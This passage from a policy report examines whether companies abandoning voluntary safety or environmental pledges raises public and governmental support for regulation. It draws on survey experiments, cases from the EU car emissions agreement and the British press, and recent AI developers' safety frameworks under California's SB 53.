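These figures give a rough idea of how much a defection could hurt an industry. If all twenty companies in an industry belonged to a voluntary programme, support for a strict law would be 32. If one company left, participation would drop to 95 per cent and support would rise to 37. The programme would then reduce support by 8 points instead of 13, losing more than a third of its political benefit.

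A departure matters more in a smaller industry. If one of six companies leaves, participation falls to 83.3 per cent, a level the researchers did not test. It lies between 95 per cent, where support was 37, and 75 per cent, where it was 40. If support changes at a steady rate between those two points, it would be:

37 + 3 × (95 − 83.3) / (95 − 75) ≈ 38.8

Support would therefore rise from 32 to about 39, and the programme would have lost roughly half its benefit.

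Most of the rise in support for a law comes from the first departure. A second departure from the group of twenty would add less than one point, estimated by the same method. One possible reason is that people see no need for a law while every company is taking part, but do see a need once one company refuses. After the first departure, the remaining nineteen companies would still be paying for the programme but would get much less protection from it.

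Only 608 officials took part, so the difference between 95 and 100 per cent participation is less certain than the overall pattern. The larger problem is that all the scenarios were hypothetical and no official saw a company leave. Officials who read about 95 per cent participation were judging a programme that one company in twenty was not part of. A company that joins and then leaves might provoke more anger, as the experiments on hypocrisy suggest, or it might leave so quietly that no official hears about it.

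The calculation probably overstates the effect of a departure in AI, because the AI industry never had full participation. The 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored on the White House commitments do not include xAI. If participation starts below 95 per cent, losing one more company in 16 would raise support for a law by only about one point. Most of the companies that abandoned AI pledges also stayed in the programmes they had joined, so their broken pledges did not reduce the number of signatories.

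### A greenwashing accusation in Switzerland

Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, came closer to testing a broken promise. He surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019 and asked each about one of two real industries, retail or car importing. Supermarkets such as Migros and Coop had promised to reduce plastic waste, and car importers had promised to sell more electric vehicles.

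Each person read one of three texts, assigned at random. The first was a comparison text that neutrally described a procedure in the Swiss parliament. The second described the industry's voluntary efforts. Retailers, for example, promised to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020, almost 5 per cent of the plastic waste from all Swiss households.

The third group read the same promises followed by an accusation of greenwashing, laid out like a magazine article. The version about retailers argued that disposable paper products were no better for the environment than plastic ones, because making paper takes more water, energy and chemicals. It accused the shops of profiting from packaged salads and sandwiches while easing customers' consciences, and called such green claims "a bold lie". To make people read it, Kolcava hid the next-page button for 20 seconds.

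Participants then rated several statements from 1 to 7, and the accusation damaged their confidence in self-regulation. Compared with the neutral text, it lowered their belief that the voluntary measures worked by 0.68 points. It also raised, by 0.48 points, their agreement that protecting the environment was not in the companies' economic interest.

Reading the accusation had almost no effect on support for laws. Kolcava asked about one law that would make companies publish reports on their progress and another that would drastically reduce the use of disposable products or of petrol and diesel cars. Neither had significantly more support among people who read the accusation than among people who read the neutral text. Compared with people who read only the promises, those who also read the accusation were 0.16 points more favourable to compulsory reports, a difference that could easily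 be due to chance.

Converting the 1-to-7 scale to a 100-point scale makes these effects easier to compare with the American ones. Confidence in self-regulation fell by about 11 points, which is as large as the effect of a full voluntary programme on American voters. Support for compulsory reports rose by less than 3 points.

### Why people lost confidence but did not want a law

Kolcava had expected support for laws to rise. His model of how people decide can be written as:

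R = R(P(L), M(L))

A person's demand for more regulation should depend on how much good she expects another law to do and how much she thinks further action would cost companies. Both depend on how much she thinks companies are already doing. If they seem to be doing a lot, there is less left for a law to achieve, and further improvements look expensive because companies have already made the cheap ones. An accusation of greenwashing should reverse this. She then thinks companies are doing less, so another law looks more useful and less expensive, and her demand for regulation should rise.

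The early steps in this chain occurred as expected. In the car group, people who read the accusation even expected regulation to cost consumers less, by 0.31 points. But R hardly changed.

This is partly because people with different politics reacted differently. Among participants on the left, and among those who cared most about the environment, reading about the voluntary measures reduced support for laws. The accusation then returned their support to roughly what it would have been if they had read neither text. People on the right began with less support for laws, and the accusation raised it, significantly in some comparisons. Kolcava did not assign people their politics, so something else that differs between the groups may explain their reactions. Still, an average over everyone can hide a real change among people who did not already favour regulation.

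An earlier survey of 1,677 Swiss adults, reported in *Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?* (Kolcava and Bernauer, 2021), suggests how such prior views work. It covered four issues, including plastic packaging and cotton clothing. People who thought that business and government generally helped each other were more supportive of self-regulation, while those who thought that one obstructed the other preferred to leave the issues to either companies or the state. Someone who thinks the state gets in the way may therefore respond to a greenwashing scandal by wanting companies to behave better rather than wanting a new law.

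Another explanation is that support was already nearly as high as it could go. Swiss participants favored restrictions on disposable products more than restrictions on petrol and diesel cars, and Kolcava thinks the accusation against retailers may have had little room to raise support further. Switzerland had been debating plastic waste for some time, and many people therefore had firm opinions before the survey began.

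The accusation against retailers also increased how responsible people felt consumers were for the problem by 0.42 points. A shopper who learns that a supermarket's paper bag is no better than plastic can stop buying packaged salads. If she thinks that will help, she may feel less need for a law. This explanation is less relevant to AI safety, because a customer who cancels a subscription does not prevent anyone from building a dangerous model.

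Kolcava's experiment was large enough to detect a big change in support for laws, but it could have missed a small one. It also measured opinions within minutes of people reading one page of text. A scandal that stays in the news for months, with campaigners and politicians calling for a specific bill, might have a larger effect.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The American experiments suggest that voluntary action has a large effect on support for laws, while the Swiss experiment suggests that discrediting such action has almost no effect. But a broken promise can only restore the support that the promise removed, and the Swiss promises seem to have removed very little. In the car group, the accusation raised support for compulsory reports by 0.24 points compared with the neutral text and by 0.27 points compared with the promises alone, so the promises themselves had lowered support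 by only about 0.03 points.

The Swiss promises may have had less effect because participants read only that "Swiss companies in the retail trade" were acting voluntarily, with two supermarkets as examples, and not that every company had joined. In the American experiments, promises also had little effect when only some companies took part.

The studies also differ in what went wrong with the programme. Kolcava's magazine article criticised the quality of the whole industry's efforts, but no company had left. For the American participants, the number of companies taking part mattered more than how much each one did. If that is also true in Switzerland, accusing every company of doing too little should have a weak effect, and the departure of a well-known member might have a stronger one. Kolcava concludes that industries can use broad but unambitious programmes to protect themselves from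 public pressure, even after critics expose the programmes' weaknesses.

On this reading, the public would react less strongly when a company weakens its safety framework than when a company openly refuses to have one. Nobody has tested this directly.

Kolcava surveyed only ordinary citizens, so his results do not show how officials or activists respond to an accusation.

### When a promise increases support for a law

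Some promises may make laws more popular. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, ran two studies on corporate practices that people disagree about, such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. They considered whether a company's decision to change its practices leads people to think the problem is under control and stop wanting a law, or draws attention to the problem and persuades people that it needs regulation.

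Researchers found that a company's announcement of a practice can increase support for a law requiring it, but the effect depends on a person's politics. They suggest that legislators could use company endorsements to win support for a bill.

This differs from the American experiments on pre-emption, but the proposed laws also differed. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice companies had adopted. Malhotra and his colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the voluntary programme. After the same announcement, a person could easily conclude that every farm should give up cages but that banning eggs would go too far.

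If a promise works as an endorsement of a practice, withdrawing it could reduce support for a law, because the company seems to have found the practice too difficult. The effect may depend on the reason the company gives. People who accept Anthropic's argument that it could not adopt the strictest safeguards alone have a reason to want a law that binds every company, while people who think the safeguards proved unworkable have a reason to oppose one.

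### What people want for AI

No published experiment seems to have told people about a broken AI safety pledge and then measured their support for a law. A useful one would need at least three groups, as Kolcava's did. One would read nothing about pledges, one would read about a pledge, and one would read about the pledge and its withdrawal. Without the first group, researchers could not tell whether the withdrawal had raised support for a law or only cancelled the effect of the pledge. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as Kolcava's 0.16 points, they would need about 1,500 people in each group.

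Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied which features of AI regulation people care about. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a choice experiment, in which people choose between two imaginary proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Either governments or technology companies would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. Each participant judged nine pairs of proposals about AI in the workplace, policing or war.

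The features varied independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 per cent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. They preferred rules written by governments to rules written by companies by only about 3 points.

Participants in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred that governments write the rules, but those in India and South Africa had no clear preference and Brazilians slightly preferred companies. On AI in the workplace, participants overall did not mind who wrote the rules.

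People might see a dropped pledge as a company choosing speed over safety, which goes against something they care about a lot. They might also see it as evidence that companies should not write their own rules, but many of them care less about who writes the rules. On average, people rated companies' proposals positively, so many seem willing to accept rules from the industry as long as there are rules. However, the experiment did not mention whether the companies had kept past promises, and people might have cared more about who wrote the rules if it had.

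### Whether distrust and support for regulation go together

The evidence is mixed on whether people who trust AI companies less are more likely to want laws, as we would expect if distrust leads people to want them. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology companies and agreement that AI requires regulation. But *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that people who trusted AI companies more were less willing to slow AI development, based on a survey of 1,099 Americans from the summer of 2023.

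The questions may explain the difference. A person who trusts OpenAI can agree that AI needs some regulation and still object to slowing it down.

Even the American survey suggests that a loss of trust would have a small effect. Suppose that news of a dropped pledge reduced trust in AI companies by 0.41 standard deviations, as much as Kolcava's accusation reduced belief in voluntary measures. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average.) In the survey, support for slowing AI was 0.27 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of lower trust. Support would therefore be expected to rise by 0.41 × 0.27, or 0.11 standard deviations. That is 0.17 points on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the difference of 0.16 that Kolcava found.

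When Bullock and colleagues controlled for how dangerous people thought AI was, the link with trust was only about half as strong, which reduces the expected rise to 0.09 points. Perceived danger had a much stronger link. If the same news raised people's worry about AI by 0.41 standard deviations, support for slowing AI would rise by about 0.31 points. These are correlations, so changing people's trust or fear might not change their opinions by these amounts. But they suggest that a dropped pledge would increase demand for laws mainly if it convinced people that AI was dangerous, and less if it only convinced them that a company was unreliable.

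People who distrust companies do not necessarily trust government. In December 2025, Fox News found that 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI but disagreed about who should regulate it (Balara, 2025). In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans most trusted independent experts from outside government and the industry to regulate it. A Harris poll for a Harvard research centre found that 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). People who have lost faith in self-regulation may therefore want a new body that they do not associate with either party.

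### How much room support has to rise

In the United States, most people already want stricter rules for AI. How much further support could rise depends on the question, and poll sponsors choose the questions. The AI Policy Institute, which publishes research to influence AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Sixty-five per cent preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models, while 22 per cent preferred voluntary review. The same month, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about specific laws (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026).

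Navigator Research is a progressive polling project, so its sponsors may welcome results that show high support for regulation. Gallup ran its 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competition with China.

| Poll | Question | Stricter option (%) | Other option (%) | Neither or unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Require independent review of the most powerful systems before release? | 89 | 12 | Not offered |
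| Verasight | Let the government block a system found to be risky? | 81 | 19 | Not offered |
| Gallup | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly? | 80 | 9 | 11 |
| Navigator Research | More regulation of AI, or less? | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| AI Policy Institute | Required government review, or voluntary? | 65 | 22 | 13 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Has government done too little to regulate AI, or too much? | 65 | 8 | 26 |
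| Verasight | Who should have the final say in safety disputes, government or companies? | 49 | 15 | 35 |

Support for compulsory independent review is already so high that it would rise by only about 11 points if a broken promise changed every opponent's mind. But more than a third of respondents are undecided about who should have the final say. The same people answered both questions, so the difference comes from what Verasight asked and whether it let them say they were unsure.

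Wording made a large difference in the AI Policy Institute's poll too. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight versions of the question. It was lowest for national security testing and highest when the choice was between no regulation and safety standards meant to stop AI from escaping human control or helping people make biological weapons. That 19-point range is larger than the effect a full voluntary programme had on the American public in the experiments on pre-emption. A politician who wants to know whether a broken promise has changed opinion would need to ask the same question, in the same words, before and after the promise was broken.

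On some questions that pollsters have repeated, support was already so high that it had little room to rise. The University of Maryland found that 80 per cent of people wanted compulsory labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), within a few points of the 2024 figure. But support for regulation in general rose to 66 per cent in Navigator Research's polling, six points higher than in December 2025. If each of its polls had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large.

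During those ten months, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but OpenAI also paused training twice after safety problems, and fears about jobs grew. The poll cannot separate the effects of these events. Comparing results from different pollsters can also mislead. *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026), a compilation by the campaign group Public Citizen, reports that YouGov found in September 2024 that 72 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry. Comparing that with Navigator's figure would suggest that support fell over two years, but Navigator's own polls show a rise.

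The international survey also suggests that support for regulation may have less room to rise for AI than it did in Switzerland. Americans' average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.4 out of 7. Kolcava's results imply average support of about 4.9 for compulsory reports among people who read the neutral text, and an accusation of greenwashing hardly raised it. However, the two questions are different, and people can agree that AI needs regulation without supporting a particular law.

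If broken promises increase support for regulation, the change may be largest among people who are still sceptical of it, as it was on the Swiss right. In the Annenberg survey, 53 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 77 per cent of Democrats. The AI Policy Institute found that only half of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required to voluntary review.

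People who already support a law can also come to want it more. In Verasight's poll, between 40 and 52 per cent of each age group strongly supported letting the government block risky systems, about half of those who supported it at all. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 40 per cent of registered voters told Fox News that federal action on AI regulation was extremely urgent, and another 37 per cent called it very urgent. A broken promise could move people from "very urgent" to "extremely urgent" without changing the share who favour a law.

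Voters rarely punish politicians for ignoring an issue they consider minor, so politicians may pay more attention when voters make AI a higher priority than when support for regulating it rises by a few points. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though they still ranked it below inflation and the economy.

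## How governments reacted when voluntary programmes failed in other industries

In experiments by Malhotra and his colleagues, officials were less keen on strict rules when companies were already acting voluntarily. Real governments have rewarded voluntary action with fewer inspections and postponed taxes. When programmes failed, some governments withdrew these rewards and others left them in place. Even when a law followed a failure, the failure was often not the law's only cause.

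### Fewer inspections for members

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 programme, named for its goals of cutting releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. The agency invited 10,167 companies and 1,294 joined. Each had to file a plan, but the EPA could not enforce it. Membership was officially "enforcement neutral", meaning that members would get no relief from normal inspections and companies that stayed out would get no extra ones.

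*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) compared this policy with the inspection records of 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995, allowing for differences in size, industry, past violations and pollution. By 1995, membership had reduced inspections of a company's plants by 26 to 37 per cent, depending on the statistical model. It had also reduced the likelihood of an enforcement action, such as a violation notice or a lawsuit, by 44 per cent. The enforcement estimate is less reliable because the effect was much smaller in 1993 and 1994 and could have been due to chance in those years.

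Companies seem to have expected the reward and to have joined mainly to impress the regulator. Those that had faced an enforcement action in the two years before the programme were about 12 percentage points more likely to join. There was no sign that companies joined to attract environmentally minded customers, and even researchers had trouble finding out who the members were.

Innes and Sam estimate that the programme also cut members' pollution substantially, though an earlier study attributed the fall to general trends. Most of the cut came in 1992 and inspections fell from 1993 onwards, so inspectors may have been rewarding results as well as promises. Innes and Sam did not test whether inspectors returned to members that missed their targets. An agency can resume normal inspections without a new law or a public announcement, so outsiders could easily miss this response to a broken pledge.

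### Germany's shelved energy tax

German officials and industry associations began discussing a voluntary agreement on carbon dioxide in 1990, but the talks had slowed by 1992. In December 1994, a few months before Berlin hosted a UN climate conference, the government threatened companies with an ordinance on waste heat and a tax on carbon and energy. Fifteen associations published a declaration in March 1995.

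German industry associations promised to cut emissions per unit of output by "up to 20%" by 2005, compared with 1987. Their declaration included no targets for individual companies and no sanctions. According to the European Environment Agency's case study *Germany*, companies joined mainly to prevent a planned tax and ordinance from coming into force. Some associations worried they would end up with both an agreement and a tax.

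The declaration promised to cut emissions by "up to" 20 per cent, so any smaller cut would also have kept the promise. Campaigners and research institutes complained that it asked for little or nothing beyond what companies would have done anyway. The government renegotiated the declaration instead of reviving the tax. The 1996 version dropped "up to", moved the starting point to 1990 and gave an economic research institute the job of checking progress.

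Even the new targets were easy to meet. After reunification in 1990, many inefficient factories in eastern Germany closed or modernised, which cut emissions without any climate policy. Kübler (1998), in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection*, calculated that industry had met most of its commitments for 2005 by 1995, before it signed the 1996 version of the pledge.

Böhringer and Frondel (2002), in *Assessing Voluntary Commitments*, explain why officials struggle to recognise this kind of failure. Officials can measure a factory's emissions but have to guess what they would have been without the promise. They usually do this by extending the earlier trend, which requires data from before the promise. Only the cement industry had enough data, and Böhringer and Frondel found no significant departure from its trend. They concluded that independent monitoring does little good if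 the targets are too easy, and that governments should negotiate harder ones.

Germany introduced an energy tax in 1999 because the Social Democrats and Greens had won power the previous autumn with plans for an ecological tax reform. Manufacturers paid reduced rates. In November 2000 the new government and industry agreed to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 28 per cent by 2005. In return, the government promised to postpone regulation and take industry's contribution into account in the tax, according to the International Energy Agency's summary, *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts*. Industry now had both an agreement and a tax, as some associations had feared, but it had kept part of its reward under the new government.

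Germany was not unusual. Böhringer and Rutherford write that campaigns for voluntary agreements led several rich countries to suspend plans for carbon taxes.

### Why officials wait

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a mathematical model of how companies, activists and a regulator influence one another over time. In the model, the government saves the cost of writing and enforcing a law if companies solve the problem themselves. This gives officials a reason to wait, and companies that understand this have less reason to act quickly, so self-regulation leads to delays.

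A much simpler calculation than theirs shows how this works. Suppose a law would cost *C* to write and enforce, another year without it would do harm worth *H*, and there is a probability *p* that companies will solve the problem during that year. Regulating now costs *C*. Waiting costs *H* + (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the government will still need the law if the companies fail. Waiting is cheaper when:

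*p* > *H* / *C*

If a law would cost €30 million and a year's harm is worth €6 million, officials should wait as long as they see more than a 20 per cent chance that companies will act. A broken pledge lowers their estimate of that chance, but it may not change their decision. If the estimate falls from 60 to 30 per cent, they should still wait, but if it falls from 30 to 10 per cent, they should regulate. Equally serious breaches can therefore lead to a law in one industry but not in another.

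Officials can also change their minds when nobody has broken a promise. If a scandal convinces them that the harm costs €15 million a year, they should wait only if *p* is above 50 per cent. If a law already exists and they only have to enforce it, at a cost of €10 million, the threshold is 60 per cent even with the original estimate of harm. A new government may care more about the harm or less about the cost. To judge whether a defection caused a law, one has to ask which of these changed.

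Egorov and Harstad also argue that, without an active regulator, companies regulate themselves to avoid or end boycotts, which helps activists and harms companies. When a regulator is active, they argue, companies do so to prevent a law, which helps companies and harms activists. A campaigner who wins a voluntary pledge in the second situation may have helped the industry escape stricter rules.

### European carmakers and the 2009 regulation

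In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised to reduce the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach the same level by 2009. The EU's own goal was stricter, at 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest.

In *On the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), the European Commission wrote that it intended to propose a law if the European carmakers missed this agreement's 2008 target or made too little progress towards it, unless the failure was caused by factors outside their control. To judge progress, it would look in particular at whether they had reached 165 to 170 grams by 2003.

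That checkpoint was lenient. New cars sold in the EU had averaged 186 grams in 1995, so a steady fall to 140 in 2008 would have brought the figure to about 158 by 2003:

186 − (186 − 140) × 8/13 ≈ 158

The European companies met the interim target in 2000, three years early. The next target was not until 2008, so they could fall behind in the meantime without missing one. The table shows average emissions in grams per kilometre, from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010).

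| Year | European carmakers | Japanese carmakers | Korean carmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | 179.6 | 184.2 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 172.0 | 178.7 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 161.4 | 164.3 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 153.7 | 151.5 |
| 2009 | 145.1 | 142.6 | 141.8 |

Between 2003 and 2006 the European companies cut their average by less than 3 grams, and they then needed to cut it by almost 20 more in two years. According to a summary published by the European Parliament, the association had already stopped repeating an assurance about the target it had given in earlier monitoring reports.

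The European Commission acted before the deadline for carmakers' voluntary CO2 targets. In January 2007, Agence Europe's *Stavros Dimas proposes tough measures to reduce CO2 emissions from private cars* (2007) reported that the environment commissioner favoured binding limits because carmakers were going to miss their targets. Three weeks later, the Commission announced in *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) that it would propose a law because "the voluntary agreement did not succeed".

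In the end the European carmakers missed their target by 12 grams. The Japanese and Korean companies missed theirs by less than 3, helped by a recession that changed what people bought. The law covered all of them. The Commission had no obvious reason to exempt the Japanese and Korean companies, because in 2006, the last full year before its decision, their averages were slightly worse than the European one.

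*Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (European Parliament and Council, 2009) set an average limit of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and made companies pay for exceeding their limits. The Commission hoped to save another 10 grams through measures such as better tyres and more biofuel. It later found that the industry had, on average, already met the 2012 requirement in 2009. The full limit applied 17 years after the carmakers made their promise and was less strict than the level the EU had once wanted by 2005.

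This is fairly strong evidence that a broken promise can lead to a law, because the Commission gave the failure as its reason and had said in advance what it would do. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, also says that recognition of the failure inspired the binding targets.

But the Commission faced other pressures too. Carbon dioxide emissions from road transport had risen by 26 per cent between 1990 and 2004, while the EU's total greenhouse gas emissions had fallen by almost 5 per cent. The EU had to meet its Kyoto climate treaty obligations, and the European Parliament was already calling for compulsory limits. Officials had become less confident that carmakers would act and more worried about the harm if they did not. The EU might eventually have passed a law even if the carmakers had reached 140 grams, because it wanted 120.

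The agreement may also have delayed the law. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued in 2007 that carmakers had used more than a decade of talks to postpone and weaken the targets. The lenient checkpoint fits that account, but the EU might not have passed a law in 1998 even without the agreement, since national governments had supported the voluntary approach.

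### Twitter and the EU disinformation code

The EU's code of practice on disinformation began in 2018 as a voluntary programme. By 2023 it had around thirty members, including Facebook, TikTok and Google, according to Agence Europe's *Twitter leaves code of practice on disinformation* (2023). Twitter had joined before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. In February 2023, the Commission said Twitter was the only major platform that had not sent a complete report on how it was following the code. Twitter's report contained little data and no commitment to support fact-checkers.

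On 26 May 2023, Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, announced that Twitter had left the EU's voluntary disinformation code. He wrote, "You can run but you can't hide." He was referring to the Digital Services Act, which from 25 August would require Twitter to deal with harmful content and assess the risks of its service every year (The Irish Times, *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says*, 2023). These requirements applied to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Euronews' *Bye bye birdie* (2023) notes that Twitter was one of them.

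The EU had adopted this law shortly before Musk took over Twitter and seven months before the company left the voluntary programme, so the exit cannot have caused it. The timing suggests that, with legal duties only three months away, Twitter had less to gain by staying and Breton had less reason to bargain with it. He could treat the exit as a small matter because the law would apply whether or not the company kept its promises.

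The code survived Twitter's departure, and in February 2025 the Commission approved it as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, with effect from 1 July. Companies can still decline to sign, but the Commission considers a large platform's compliance when judging whether the platform is controlling the risks of disinformation, and the platform's annual audit must cover its commitments. This change was also planned before Twitter left, as the members had rewritten the code in 2022 with the new law in mind.

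The Commission did use the law to fine Twitter, by then renamed X, €120 million in December 2025. The fine was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data, not for leaving the code.

### The British press after phone hacking

British newspapers offer a clearer comparison between a defection and a scandal, because the two happened within six months of each other. The newspapers funded their own complaints body, the Press Complaints Commission, and could leave it at any time. In January 2011 Northern & Shell, which published the Daily Express and the Daily Star, stopped paying. The commission then stopped handling complaints about its titles, but the government did not change the system.

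On 4 July The Guardian reported that News of the World journalists had hacked the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. Nine days later the prime minister, David Cameron, announced the details of a public inquiry under the judge Brian Leveson. Ministers had tolerated another publisher's open exit from the complaints body, but they reacted within days to the conduct of the News of the World, whose owner had remained a member.

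The scandal had made reform urgent, and Northern and Shell's exit influenced the debate that followed by illustrating the system's main weakness, that a publisher could escape the rules by ceasing to pay. Leveson's report of November 2012 recommended a new self-regulatory body, independent of both the industry and politicians, and a law that would let another body check that the new one met certain standards.

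Earlier governments had threatened the press and then backed down. In 1990 a committee under the lawyer David Calcutt recommended giving newspapers 18 months to prove that self-regulation could work. Calcutt reviewed the results in 1993, decided that self-regulation had failed, and recommended a tribunal set up by law. The government did not create one. By 2011, publishers had good reason to doubt that they would lose their independence if self-regulation failed again.

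The threat after Leveson was more serious, but the government never carried it out in full. In 2013 Parliament passed a measure that could have made newspapers outside an approved regulator pay their opponents' legal costs even when the newspapers won. Ministers never brought it into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

Most large publishers, including Northern and Shell, instead joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which opened in September 2014 and did not apply for official approval. Members sign a contract that binds them for a fixed period, and the organisation can fine them up to £1 million for serious or systematic failings. The industry had corrected the weakness that Northern and Shell exposed, but had avoided checks by the body Leveson wanted to oversee the new system. A defection can therefore lead companies to strengthen their own rules, at least when a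 scandal has made the alternative look worse.

### When a government carries on

Failed voluntary programmes are easier to find when they led to a law. The law's preamble records the broken promise, as in the EU's regulation on cars, and historians and campaigners can work backwards from it. A government that does nothing leaves much less evidence. Böhringer and Frondel cite a count of more than 350 voluntary environmental schemes in rich countries by 2000, most of them unknown outside their own industries. Estimates based on the famous cases would therefore probably overstate how often failure leads to regulation.

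England's Public Health Responsibility Deal is one of the better-known cases in which a government continued with a voluntary programme. The coalition government launched it in March 2011 to persuade companies to make pledges about food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. Just before the launch, six health organisations, including the British Medical Association and the Royal College of Physicians, refused to sign the alcohol pledges. They complained that the pledges were too vague to measure, that the drinks industry had too much influence over them, and that the government had not said what it would do if the pledges failed.

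The organisations had helped to discuss the pledges but had not adopted them, so they broke no promise by refusing. Still, the people best placed to vouch for the programme had publicly rejected it. Ministers launched it anyway, with pledges such as putting unit and health information on more than 80 per cent of alcoholic drinks by the end of 2013.

The refusal gave ministers little reason to change course. They had designed the programme as an alternative to regulation, no results were available yet, and the drinks companies were still taking part. Officials in the American experiments also gave the most weight to company participation.

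In March 2012 the government announced plans for a minimum price per unit of alcohol, which would have stopped shops from selling very cheap drink. It shelved the plans in July 2013, and Cancer Research UK and the Faculty of Public Health then left the Responsibility Deal in protest. Ministers continued the programme without them.

The programme lapsed after the 2015 general election. In March 2016 the new government announced a tax on sugary drinks, a measure that the food part of the programme had been meant to make unnecessary. By then campaigners had spent years publicising childhood obesity, and the government's own public health agency had recommended a sugar tax. These are more likely causes of the tax than a dispute about alcohol pledges five years earlier, especially as the tax did not apply to alcohol.

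## How governments have reacted to dropped AI pledges

In August 2025, 60 members of the British Parliament signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking a safety pledge. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without a safety report. The lawmakers said this set a "dangerous precedent", according to TIME magazine's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025). They asked Google to treat a model as released once the public can use it, and to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

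This is the clearest case of politicians objecting specifically to a broken AI pledge. But they signed as individuals, not on behalf of the government that had co-hosted the Seoul summit, and they could not penalise Google.

Governments with such powers have turned some pledges into legal duties, begun to investigate whether companies misled consumers, and asked for new pledges. Officials rarely say that a dropped pledge made them act, so evidence of its influence has to come from their earlier plans, their stated reasons and the problem their new rules address.

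### State laws on safety frameworks

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

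California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little or inconsistently. By then, companies had abandoned five of the six pledges described earlier. Google's late report and xAI's unfinished draft would both fit the legislators' complaint.

However, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had wanted a law before any of those defections. In February 2024 he introduced SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols and outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. He argued that it would mostly require companies to do safety testing they had already promised. The legislature passed it that August, when only one of the six defections, OpenAI's reported shortfall in computing power, had come to light. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the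 bill.

California adopted SB 53 after five defections from voluntary pledges, but the law was weaker than an earlier bill that legislators had passed after only one. The pledges seem to have influenced SB 53 mainly by giving legislators a model to copy. Broken pledges may have helped justify SB 53, but they did not create the demand for a law.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and is due to take effect in January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Its sponsors had also introduced a bill well before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

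### Weakening a framework within the law

Both state laws let a company weaken its framework. Under SB 53, a company that makes a significant change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must follow whichever version is current, and it may not make materially false statements about its compliance unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

While SB 53 was before the legislature, Anthropic supported it, arguing that without such a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. Less than six months later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Gallagher explains that the law did not prevent this because the promise was only in the company's voluntary policy, and the separate document Anthropic had written to comply with the law attached no binding safeguards to its risk levels.

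SB 53 makes companies disclose and explain any changes that loosen a safeguard, which addresses quiet revisions but leaves companies free to make the changes. If legislators had been reacting mainly to weakened pledges, they would probably have tried to limit such changes, for example by requiring a notice period or an outside review.

Holding a company to its current framework can also be difficult. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework required new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project, Gallagher's organisation, that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later added that Google had run more. A week after the update, Google released Gemini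 3.1 Pro with its own safety information, which suggested that Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

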